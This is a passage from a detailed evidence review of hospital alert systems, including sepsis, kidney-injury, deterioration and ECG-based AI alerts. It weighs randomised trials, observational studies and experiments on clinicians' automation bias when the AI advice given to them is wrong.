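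A 2024 trial in a Thai hospital randomly assigned emergency department shifts to use either a machine-learning alert, shown on a display visible to all staff, or the conventional alert based on fixed rules. Taj and colleagues mention no required response to the display. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour on the machine-learning shifts and 60.1% on the others. The group sizes imply a true difference of roughly 0.5 to 16 percentage points, and allowing for the grouping into shifts would probably widen that range. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter on the machine-learning shifts, at 46 minutes compared with 50. Most patients were already getting antibiotics quickly, so the better model could save little time.

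Both trials measured how quickly patients with sepsis were treated. Neither result shows how many people without an infection received antibiotics because of a false alert. A hospital could improve the same figures by treating everyone the software flagged.

### A prompt for senior review that changed nothing

The trial closest to the usual rule took place in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports this stepped-wedge trial of software that calculated, on arrival and again after two hours, the risk that a child not yet in shock would develop it. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Implementation trial of predictive modeling to enhance diagnosis and improve treatment*, the developers designed the models for children in whom a clinician already had some suspicion of sepsis.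 They did this to limit the overuse of antibiotics and alert fatigue, which is declining attention to alerts after many have proved false or useless.

The alert prompted the clinicians treating the child to monitor the child closely, run a full set of tests for organ damage and involve a senior emergency physician immediately. The treating clinicians still made all decisions about care, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation Trial of Predictive Modeling to Enhance Diagnosis and Improve Treatment*, another copy of the registry entry.

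Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 met the criteria for analysis. The main outcome was whether the child received both an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of the first suspicion of sepsis. This happened in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.88). The alert also made no detectable difference to how soon antibiotics started or how many children went into shock with low blood pressure.

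Starting from 38.9%, the wide interval is compatible with a true figure between about 28% and 54%, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), Bajaj and Scott, who worked on the trial, offer another explanation. The hospitals had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years and had good triage, so a prompt may have had little to add. They think such tools could do more in hospitals without these advantages. Clinicians liked the alert and kept using it after the trial. Some saw it as a safety net against a rare catastrophic miss, but a trial of 1,331 visits is far too small to test whether it prevents them.

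The main outcome is also a poor measure of reassessment. If the senior physician examined a child and correctly decided against fluid, the trial counted the case as a failure, so it could have missed a real improvement in judgment. The lack of a detectable effect on shock is harder to explain this way, although that estimate is imprecise too (adjusted odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.53 to 2.46).

### SCREEN and the problem of the pandemic

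The largest trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule rather than machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for the trial, which covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The software gave one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness, and sent an alert if a patient had two or more points within 12 hours. On wards that had not yet started using the alerts, the software calculated them but hid them from staff.

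The alert appeared in the bedside nurse's worklist with instructions to tell the medical team and document that a physician had received the message. It also went to the nurse in charge of the ward on a mobile device. When a physician opened the patient's record, a pop-up prompted them to assess the patient and record whether the condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours, and answering "no" silenced it for 12. Managers could see how often and how quickly their staff responded, and they received a report every two weeks.

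SCREEN tested an alert that required reassessment but left treatment to the medical team's discretion. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, the workflow recommended steps such as a lactate test, fluids and antibiotics where appropriate. The hospitals had adopted a one-hour sepsis bundle, but the trial did not monitor whether staff completed it.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 60,055 ward admissions. The figures here are from Critical Care Reviews. The first four rows include only patients whose data triggered an alert, whether or not staff could see it. The other rows include all ward patients in the analysis, except that the dialysis row excludes those already on dialysis or starting it within 48 hours.

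| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% | – |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% | – |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% | – |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% | – |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
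| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |

Staff did not treat the alert as an order. Physicians acknowledged it for 72.3% of flagged patients, but only about one flagged patient in seven had a lactate test within 12 hours. The share who received fluids within that time still more than doubled. Critical Care Reviews does not list fluid overload, the danger that worried Hart in Nevada, among the outcomes, so the figures don't show whether the extra fluid harmed anyone.

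The mortality result depends on the adjustment. The raw death rates were nearly the same, but the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the wards with the visible alert treated more of their patients during the pandemic. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. A sicker group with the same death rate may well have received better care. After the adjustment, mortality was 15% lower with the alert, or one fewer death for every 206 patients screened. However, a statistical model can only imperfectly separate the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic, and the estimated benefit depends on how well it did so.

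In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, the physician Cifu argues that hospitals should not change their practice because of this trial. He considers the benefit minuscule and sees the extra resuscitation calls, dialysis and *C. difficile* infections as signs of overtreatment. His figure of 1,000 patients screened per life saved is wrong because it treats the raw mortality difference of 0.1 percentage points as a benefit, when raw mortality was slightly higher with the alert. His objection to the outcome measure is stronger, since a patient who went home and died a week later counted as alive, and patients with the visible alert went home slightly sooner.

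The estimates of harm in the table rely on the same kind of adjustment as the mortality benefit, so accepting the lower mortality means taking the extra infections and dialysis seriously too. Blaming the pandemic for the harms would also cast doubt on the benefit. More antibiotic use could plausibly explain the increase in *C. difficile*, but patients did not spend more days on antibiotics overall. They also had fewer new infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria (adjusted odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.99), which is hard to explain by overtreatment alone.

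SCREEN avoids an error that inflates the benefit in many before-and-after studies of alerts. As Arabi and colleagues explain in their plan, an alert leads staff to diagnose milder cases of sepsis. The death rate among diagnosed patients then falls even if nobody's treatment improves. SCREEN counted deaths among all ward patients, so extra diagnoses could not lower the rate.

This error also weakens *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 analysis that pooled 6 randomised and 30 non-randomised studies of sepsis alerts. The pooled relative risk of death was 0.71, a reduction twice as large as in SCREEN. The statistical method used the non-randomised studies as the starting estimate, so any exaggeration in them probably carried over into the result.

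### Kidney alerts and the limits of information

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up as a rise in blood creatinine. Software can detect this rise from two laboratory results, so the diagnosis is much less uncertain with kidney injury alerts than with sepsis alerts. If a kidney injury alert fails to help, the response to the alert is a more likely reason than false alarms.

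*A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes a 2015 trial in which Wilson's group randomised 2,393 adults with kidney injury at one American hospital. For half of them, the system paged the clinician and a pharmacist and included a link to treatment guidelines. The page did not recommend a particular treatment, and care did not change. Recipients did not visit the linked website more often, and referrals to kidney specialists did not rise significantly. The odds ratios for death (1.16, interval 0.81 to 1.68) and dialysis (1.25, interval 0.90 to 1.74) showed no sign of benefit.

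Wilson's group published a further trial in the BMJ in 2021. In non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alert than with usual care, according to the introduction to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report. A difference in one type of hospital can arise by chance, especially if researchers examine several subgroups, but it could also be real. An alert might lead a doctor to give fluid the patient cannot excrete or stop a drug the patient needs, and a small hospital may have no kidney specialist to advise against it. This explanation is speculative, but the result is a reason to count deaths even when an alert only provides information.

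According to the same introduction, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported that kidney alerts improved patients' outcomes, while the three randomised trials gave less favourable results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality. Patients with alerts saw kidney specialists more often, received dialysis more often and took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Their kidney injury was also less likely to get worse. The alerts seem to change care, but some changes, such as more dialysis, are not clearly good for patients.

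*Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a 2013 trial of a general deterioration alert among 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The software identified patients at much higher risk than others and sent real-time alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts did not change the share of flagged patients who moved to intensive care or the share who died.

The CONCERN trial instead tested software that looks for patterns in nurses' charting that suggest worry about a patient, such as added comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that other staff rarely read these comments, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the vital signs change. The software shows the rest of the team what a nurse already suspects. This can be useful in a trial because a physician may learn of a concern that would otherwise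 have stayed in the chart, although in an accuracy study it would look like the circularity that made Epic's first sepsis model seem better than it was.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes a plan for a cluster-randomised trial at two sites, measuring deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, readmissions and unplanned transfers to intensive care. The protocol classes these transfers as a bad outcome, but an effective alert might increase them by prompting staff to move patients before they collapse. A rise in transfers would therefore be hard to interpret without the number of deaths.

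### Heart tracings and the decision to order a scan

Trials of AI-read heart tracings separate the software's signal from the clinician's decision more clearly than most sepsis trials do. In the EAGLE trial, published in 2021, software searched routine tracings for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm or rule this out. The trial randomised 120 care teams at 45 American primary care sites and included 22,641 adults without known heart failure.

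When a tracing was positive, the clinician received an email suggesting a scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it received further emails. The decision whether to order the scan remained with the clinician, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

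Clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the other group (odds ratio 1.32, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). Among patients with a positive tracing, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Clinicians scanned more of these patients, but the total number of scans did not rise substantially. Shaulian and colleagues note that the trial did not show whether the extra diagnoses led to better treatment or longer lives.

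Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tried a similar on-screen alert on 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose attending physicians were not heart specialists. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in the alert group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 1.1% in the control group (hazard ratio 1.50, interval 1.11 to 2.03). The alerts did not lead physicians to order more scans overall, but 34.2% of scans in the alert group found the condition, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Physicians who received alerts seem to have chosen patients for scans better, perhaps because they consulted heart specialists more often about those at high risk. Mortality did not change. Taj and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias because the team altered the main outcome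 and the follow-up period, and updated the public registry only after data collection ended.

The other Taiwanese trial, with 39 physicians, gives the best randomised evidence that an alert can save lives. The software estimated each patient's risk of dying soon and sent the responsible physician a report and a warning. A high risk of death does not indicate any single treatment, so physicians had to work out what was wrong. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the other group had died. If the groups were of equal size, the true reduction was probably between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk tracings (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90), as would be expected if the alert worked. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at low risk of bias, but it is a single trial from 2024, and another team would need to repeat it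 elsewhere.

### Which responses went with better results

The following table arranges the main trials by what the alert asked of staff. A dash means that Taj and colleagues give no result.

| Response attached to the alert | Trial | Effect on care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with a link to guidelines | Kidney injury, 2015 | None found | None found |
| Display for all staff | Thai emergency department | Slightly faster antibiotics | – |
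| Flag for the physician, message to a pharmacist | American emergency department | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner | More days alive and out of hospital |
| Warning that the patient may die | Taiwanese heart tracings, 2024 | – | Fewer deaths |
| Suggested scan, with reminders | EAGLE | More scans of flagged patients | More diagnoses |
| Physician assesses and records a judgment | SCREEN | More tests, fluids and antibiotics | Fewer deaths after adjustment, some harms |
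| Monitoring, tests and a senior physician | Colorado | None found | None found |

Alerts seem to change care more reliably when someone has to answer them. EAGLE and SCREEN both required a recorded response, and in both, clinicians did more for flagged patients. The kidney page and the messages to the nurse manager had little or no effect. But clinicians in the Colorado trial were asked to do a great deal in response to the alert, and it had no measurable effect. Mortality fell in the Taiwan trial even though the warning named no specific treatment. The trials also differed in illness, software and existing quality of care, so requiring a response can't fully explain the results.

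Existing care may matter most in intensive care units, where staff already watch patients closely. Arabi and colleagues' plan for SCREEN mentions two earlier intensive care trials, with 442 and 417 patients, that compared electronic sepsis screening with usual care and found no difference in treatment or survival. A third trial, in two intensive care units, added a machine-learning algorithm to an existing alert. The care team evaluated each flagged patient and began the sepsis bundle if appropriate, which is almost exactly the usual rule. The average stay fell from 13.0 to 10.3 days, and mortality also fell. Both groups had an alert and a care team to respond, so the result suggests that the better signal helped, but the trial did not test the effect of the team's evaluation.

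### The comparison that is missing

None of these trials randomised how clinicians responded to an alert. The Thai trial compared two signals, and most of the others compared an alert with no alert. Settling whether clinicians should examine the patient first would require the trial proposed earlier, which compares two responses to the same alert. Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to 31 May 2026 and found six randomised trials, none of which made this comparison. A newer trial, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), randomised 66 emergency physicians in San Diego, but it tested feedback from a language model on the quality of their sepsis care, not an alert.

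Without that comparison, the trials support the usual rule only indirectly. Physicians chose the treatment in the two large trials with lower mortality, SCREEN and the Taiwanese warning, so it is possible to reduce deaths without letting an alert order anything. No comparable result supports automatic treatment. These trials did not test it against reassessment, though, so it could still prove better for some patients, particularly those in shock.

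A direct comparison would have to be large. Arabi and colleagues planned SCREEN for 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from about 3.1% to 2.5%, and the difference between two responses to the same alert could easily be smaller. Researchers would need fewer patients if they enrolled only flagged patients, who die more often. Randomising whole wards would spare physicians from following opposite instructions for patients in neighbouring beds.

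## Studies of alert systems in use at hospitals

Most hospitals switch an alert on for everyone without a trial. Researchers must then use ordinary patient records to find out whether it helped, and few have done so. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, measured the effect on treatment or survival. One was the randomised Thai trial described earlier. The other two were observational studies, one of TREWS and one of a deep learning alert like COMPOSER.

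Without random assignment, researchers need a comparison group of patients to estimate what would have happened without the alert. They have tried several, and each leaves open different explanations for the results.

### Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, the system behind the FDA-cleared sepsis flag, at five hospitals. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, but the mortality result comes from only 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics.

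The researchers divided the patients flagged by the software according to how clinicians responded. To respond, a physician or another clinician who could prescribe opened the alert, judged whether the patient had sepsis, and entered that judgment in the record. If the clinician agreed with the alert within three hours, the patient counted as confirmed. Everyone else went into the comparison group, whether the clinician agreed later, disagreed or never answered. A confirmation was a judgment about the diagnosis, which a clinician could make from the chart without examining the patient again.

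*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% in the confirmed group and 17.6% in the other. The review also cautions that the clinicians' response was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

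Patients whose alerts were answered quickly probably differed from those whose alerts were not. A clinician can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with a cough, a high fever and falling blood pressure. A patient with liver disease, no fever and vague confusion is harder to judge, and may be more likely to die however fast anyone responds. This is confounding by clinician response, in which something about the patient affects both how the clinician responds to the alert and whether the patient survives.

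A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of patients with an obvious infection die, and 25% of those with a puzzling one, whatever anyone does about the alert. If 80% of the confirmed group have an obvious infection but only 58% of the comparison group do, then 13.0% of the confirmed group and 16.3% of the comparison group will die, a gap of 3.3 percentage points even though confirming the alert had no effect on survival.

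Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity, which should remove part of any such gap. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which usually omits a clinician's uncertainty. It also usually omits conditions on the ward at that hour, which can delay both the response to the alert and the treatment. The study could instead understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to patients who look close to death, because the confirmed group would then start out sicker.

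Faster treatment is a plausible reason for the lower mortality. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* cites a study of TREWS by Henry and colleagues in which antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner. However, clinicians confirm an alert when they suspect an infection, and they might have ordered antibiotics just as early without the software.

Later accounts tend to omit these cautions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the work a trial that showed reduced mortality, though nobody assigned patients to groups. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* attributes the result to a study of over 590,000 encounters without mentioning that the mortality comparison used only a small share of them.

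Even if quick confirmation does save lives, that doesn't settle whether a hospital should install the software. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study can't show how they would have done without one. In some hospitals the alternative would be an older alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up based on fixed rules.

Confounding by response is a more serious problem in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a one-year study that at first appears to support the usual rule directly. Of 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 set off an alert that invited staff to review the patient's treatment but did not require them to. Of the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the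 other patients with alerts, whom the researchers called the usual care group.

That is about 15 arrests, compared with 31 in the usual care group. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would be counted in the usual care group unless the researchers excluded such cases. If about half of the 31 arrests happened before anyone came, timing alone would explain the difference. The three-hour limit in the TREWS study makes this error much less likely. The cardiac arrest study also combines reassessment and treatment in one category, so it can't show which helped.

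### San Diego before and after COMPOSER

In the main COMPOSER study, Boussina and colleagues compared all patients who developed sepsis early in their stay at San Diego's two emergency departments before and after the alert went live on 7 December 2022. They did not divide patients by response to the alert, which went to a nurse who could take the concern to a physician.

The study included 5,065 patients from the 705 days before the alert's launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The researchers estimated that the alert lowered mortality by 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), which equals 22 more survivors in five months.

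The observed death rate fell by less than the estimated 1.9 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. To estimate what the rate would have been without the alert, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the monthly death rates before the launch, accounting for the season, the number of visits, COVID-19, and patients' age and severity of illness. The model predicted that 11.4% of patients would have died after the launch without the alert. So 1.1 of the 1.9 points come from a predicted rise in mortality that did not occur.

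Some correction for season is sensible, because patients with sepsis do worse in winter and most of the five months were in winter. But the earlier data began in January 2021, so the model's estimate of winter's effect came mainly from two pandemic winters. Although the model adjusted for COVID-19 infection, it may still have predicted too many deaths for the winter of 2022–23.

The changes in treatment also look too small to have saved 22 lives. After the launch, 84.6% of patients received antibiotics on time, compared with a forecast of 82.8%. Even if this gain applied to all 1,152 patients, only about 21 more people would have received antibiotics on time, and the timely treatment would have to have saved nearly all of them. Other changes may have contributed. Among patients with shock or low blood pressure, 59.3% received the full volume of fluid on time, compared with a forecast of 53.9%,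 and some patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the time limit. Bundle completion improved in both departments, but mortality fell significantly only at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that the nurses' messages to physicians explain the benefit. After adjustment, antibiotics started about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify the physician immediately than when the nurse left the alert unanswered. But they also started about 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that treatment or tests were already under way, and the alert can hardly have caused that difference. The nurses' answers may simply reflect how obvious the infection was, as in the TREWS study.

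The hospital ran no other improvement projects in those months, according to Boussina and colleagues. But launching COMPOSER was itself a large project, with surveys of nurses, teaching sessions and frequent feedback, and Shashikumar and colleagues later described it as part of a quality improvement initiative. Nurses who have just had lessons on sepsis may recognise it sooner even without software. The number of patients who met the definition of sepsis also rose, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the extra cases were milder, they would lower the death rate, though the patients' organ failure scores and lactate levels were no better than before.

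### Automatic calls to the rapid response team in New Jersey

A before-and-after study is more convincing if it also follows similar patients whom the change did not affect. Nahass and colleagues (2026) included such a group in their study of the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey.

At these hospitals, the software messaged the rapid response team's phones when a patient scored 60 or more. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the message included the main reason for the alert. The health system chose to alert this team, rather than the ward nurse or attending physician, to avoid delays and extra work. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sent no message if the patient was already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or had set off a rapid response call or sepsis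 alert in the previous six hours.

The software summoned people but did not order treatment. The team assessed the patient and decided whether to do anything more. After feedback from physicians, the health system also wrote a guideline stating that AI tools should add to physicians' own assessments and decisions, not replace them.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Nahass and colleagues found little change among patients with scores of 55 to 59, just too low to trigger an automatic call to the team.

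This comparison band is the study's best answer to the objection that mortality was falling anyway, because better staffing or a milder flu season should have helped patients who scored 58 about as much as those who scored 61.

The comparison band does less to rule out other explanations. The health system's chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the hospitals organised their response teams as they introduced the software. Better teams would mainly help the patients they visited, who were concentrated above the threshold, so the comparison band can't separate the effect of the score from that of a better team. Any general improvement that helped the sickest patients most would also show up mainly above 60. The health system was also completing its move to Epic's record system during the rollout, which may have changed care in some hospitals.

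After adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower, but the Becker's Hospital Review headline *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* presents this as an 18% drop in deaths. Odds and deaths fall by different proportions when deaths are common. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds corresponds to a rate of about 19.8%, which is a drop of 3.3 percentage points, or roughly 14%. The headline also credits the system with the drop, whereas Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result as an association.

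Extra team visits can't easily account for even the smaller figure. About 12 more patients in every 100 had a rapid response call. If these 12 had the average risk of death, fewer than three would have died without a visit, so the visits could not have prevented 3.3 deaths. The extra visits may have gone to patients at unusually high risk, or the team may have reached other patients sooner. Staff training could also have improved care for patients the team never saw. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", and the researchers credit a combination of education, awareness, alerts and automatic calls.

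Six months after the system-wide launch, and before peer review, the health system told Becker's that mortality had fallen by 15% and that the tool had saved about 100 lives. The second figure is an estimate of how many more patients would have died if mortality had stayed at its 2023 level, not a count of identifiable patients. It assumes that the tool caused the whole fall.

Other research gives a reason to credit any benefit in New Jersey more to the team's response than to the score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, and Epic's index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that nurses can calculate by hand. At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS. If the New Jersey benefit is real, the same team might achieve more with a better score. But one hour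 is very little time to prevent so many deaths, which is also a reason to doubt the size of the benefit.

### Either side of the threshold at Stanford

Stanford's system sends an alert when the same index reaches 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is hardly different from one whose score peaks at 66, and a single blood pressure reading may account for the gap. Yet only the nurse and physician of the patient who reaches 66 are alerted and told to meet. If patients just above the threshold do clearly better than patients just below it, the alert is the most likely reason.

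Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. The risk of a bad outcome normally rises smoothly with the score. Researchers draw one line through the results below the threshold and another through those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at 65. If the alert has no effect, the lines should meet. The method doesn't require comparison with an earlier period, so gradual improvement in care can't produce the gap.

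Gallo and colleagues studied an alert among 9,938 patients on four general wards in 2021 and 2022, using each patient's highest score. The main analysis included only the roughly 950 patients whose scores were within seven points of the alert threshold. The alert lowered the risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

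The researchers checked whether anything else changed at a score of 65, and found that age and other illnesses did not. They also repeated the analysis on patients without alerts, from the same wards before the launch and from other wards, and found no significant gap (2.7 points higher above the line, interval −3.7 to 9.1). This second check matters because the researchers ignored scores after a patient's first escalation. A patient could count as a 66 only by reaching that score without an escalation, which might make patients above the line look healthier even if the alert did nothing.

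The result is still fragile, because the confidence interval included zero once the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The finding also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Staff may already know that a patient with a score of 85 is in danger, so an alert would add less.

Escalation is also an ambiguous outcome. In New Jersey, more calls to the rapid response team suggested that the alert was working, while at Stanford fewer calls counted as success. After a nurse and physician meet about a patient, they may solve the problem early enough that they don't need the team, or they may feel that they have the situation under control and fail to call when they should. Deaths would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the estimated change in deaths was −0.4 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, which is too wide to tell.

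*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for the Stanford project, explains why both nurses and physicians are alerted. Nurses spend most of the day on one ward, while physicians move between several and may not know what the nurse has noticed. At the meeting, they combine their information before either decides what to do.

### How the results fit with the randomised trials

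The four main studies followed different patients, but their estimates for deaths can be set side by side.

| System | Who assessed the patient or the alert | Estimated change in deaths, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Physician or other prescriber | −3.3 | −5.1 to −1.7 |
| COMPOSER | Nurse, then physician | −1.9 | −3.5 to −0.3 |
| New Jersey | Rapid response team | About −3.3, converted from the odds | – |
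| Stanford | Nurse and physician together | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Stanford's method is the most resistant to bias, but its interval is wide enough to include all the other estimates and no effect. The other three relative reductions are between about 14% and 19%, close to the 15% in the SCREEN trial. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four figures depend on statistical adjustment and hospitals are less likely to publish a study if mortality rose after they installed an alert.

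The randomised trials give mixed support. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Kollef's group that sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team, much as in New Jersey, and found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Transfers did not increase significantly in New Jersey either, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. NEJM Journal Watch reports a cluster-randomised trial of software that analyses nurses' charting, the approach used in CONCERN. In 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died with the software and 0.95% without it.

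The Colorado result showed that differences in how staff had to respond can't fully explain why some trials found no benefit. The benefit reported in the observational studies may come from better training, better teams or easier patients rather than from the software. The calculations for San Diego and New Jersey suggest that at least part of it probably does, so a hospital that installs an alert should expect a smaller gain than these studies report.

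The studies also differ in how well they could detect harm from false alarms. The TREWS and COMPOSER analyses included only patients with sepsis. If a false alert led to fatal fluid overload in someone without sepsis, neither analysis would count the death. The New Jersey and Stanford studies included patients with high scores whatever their diagnosis, so deaths from needless treatment would count against the alert.

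In all four arrangements, clinicians considered the alert and then decided on treatment. Like the randomised trials, these studies did not compare clinicians' decisions with automatic orders.

Hospitals that introduce an alert in stages could produce better evidence at little extra cost. RWJBarnabas Health started with one hospital in May 2023, added three later that year and added the rest in 2024. If a health system ran this kind of rollout as a stepped-wedge trial and calculated scores at the hospitals still waiting without showing them to staff, researchers could compare patients with the same scores in the same months, with and without a call to the team. Training staff at every hospital before the first launch would help separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the training.

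## Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice

The usual rule assumes that clinicians can still judge for themselves after seeing an alert, but hospital records rarely show whether they do. Experimenters can test this more directly because they control the advice. They give some clinicians deliberately wrong advice, then compare their answers with those of clinicians who had correct advice or none.

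### When the advice is wrong

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of a deliberately biased model. According to HealthDay (2023), clinicians read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that each patient's condition was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

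Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions alone lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. These figures imply an unaided accuracy of about 73%. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, about 9 points below the unaided level. That drop is about twice the gain from the standard model with explanations. On these figures, misleading advice in about one case in three would cancel out the benefit of good advice in the rest.

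Wrong advice can mislead even specialists who have the original evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, but they were wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

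Part of this effect may have little to do with machines. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* presented physicians with chest X-rays and diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians under both labels. A hospital that has a colleague pass on every alert may therefore gain little protection if the colleague simply repeats it.

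Language models raise the same problem, and their mistakes are fluently written. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

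Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. If these averages cover all six cases, as they seem to, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

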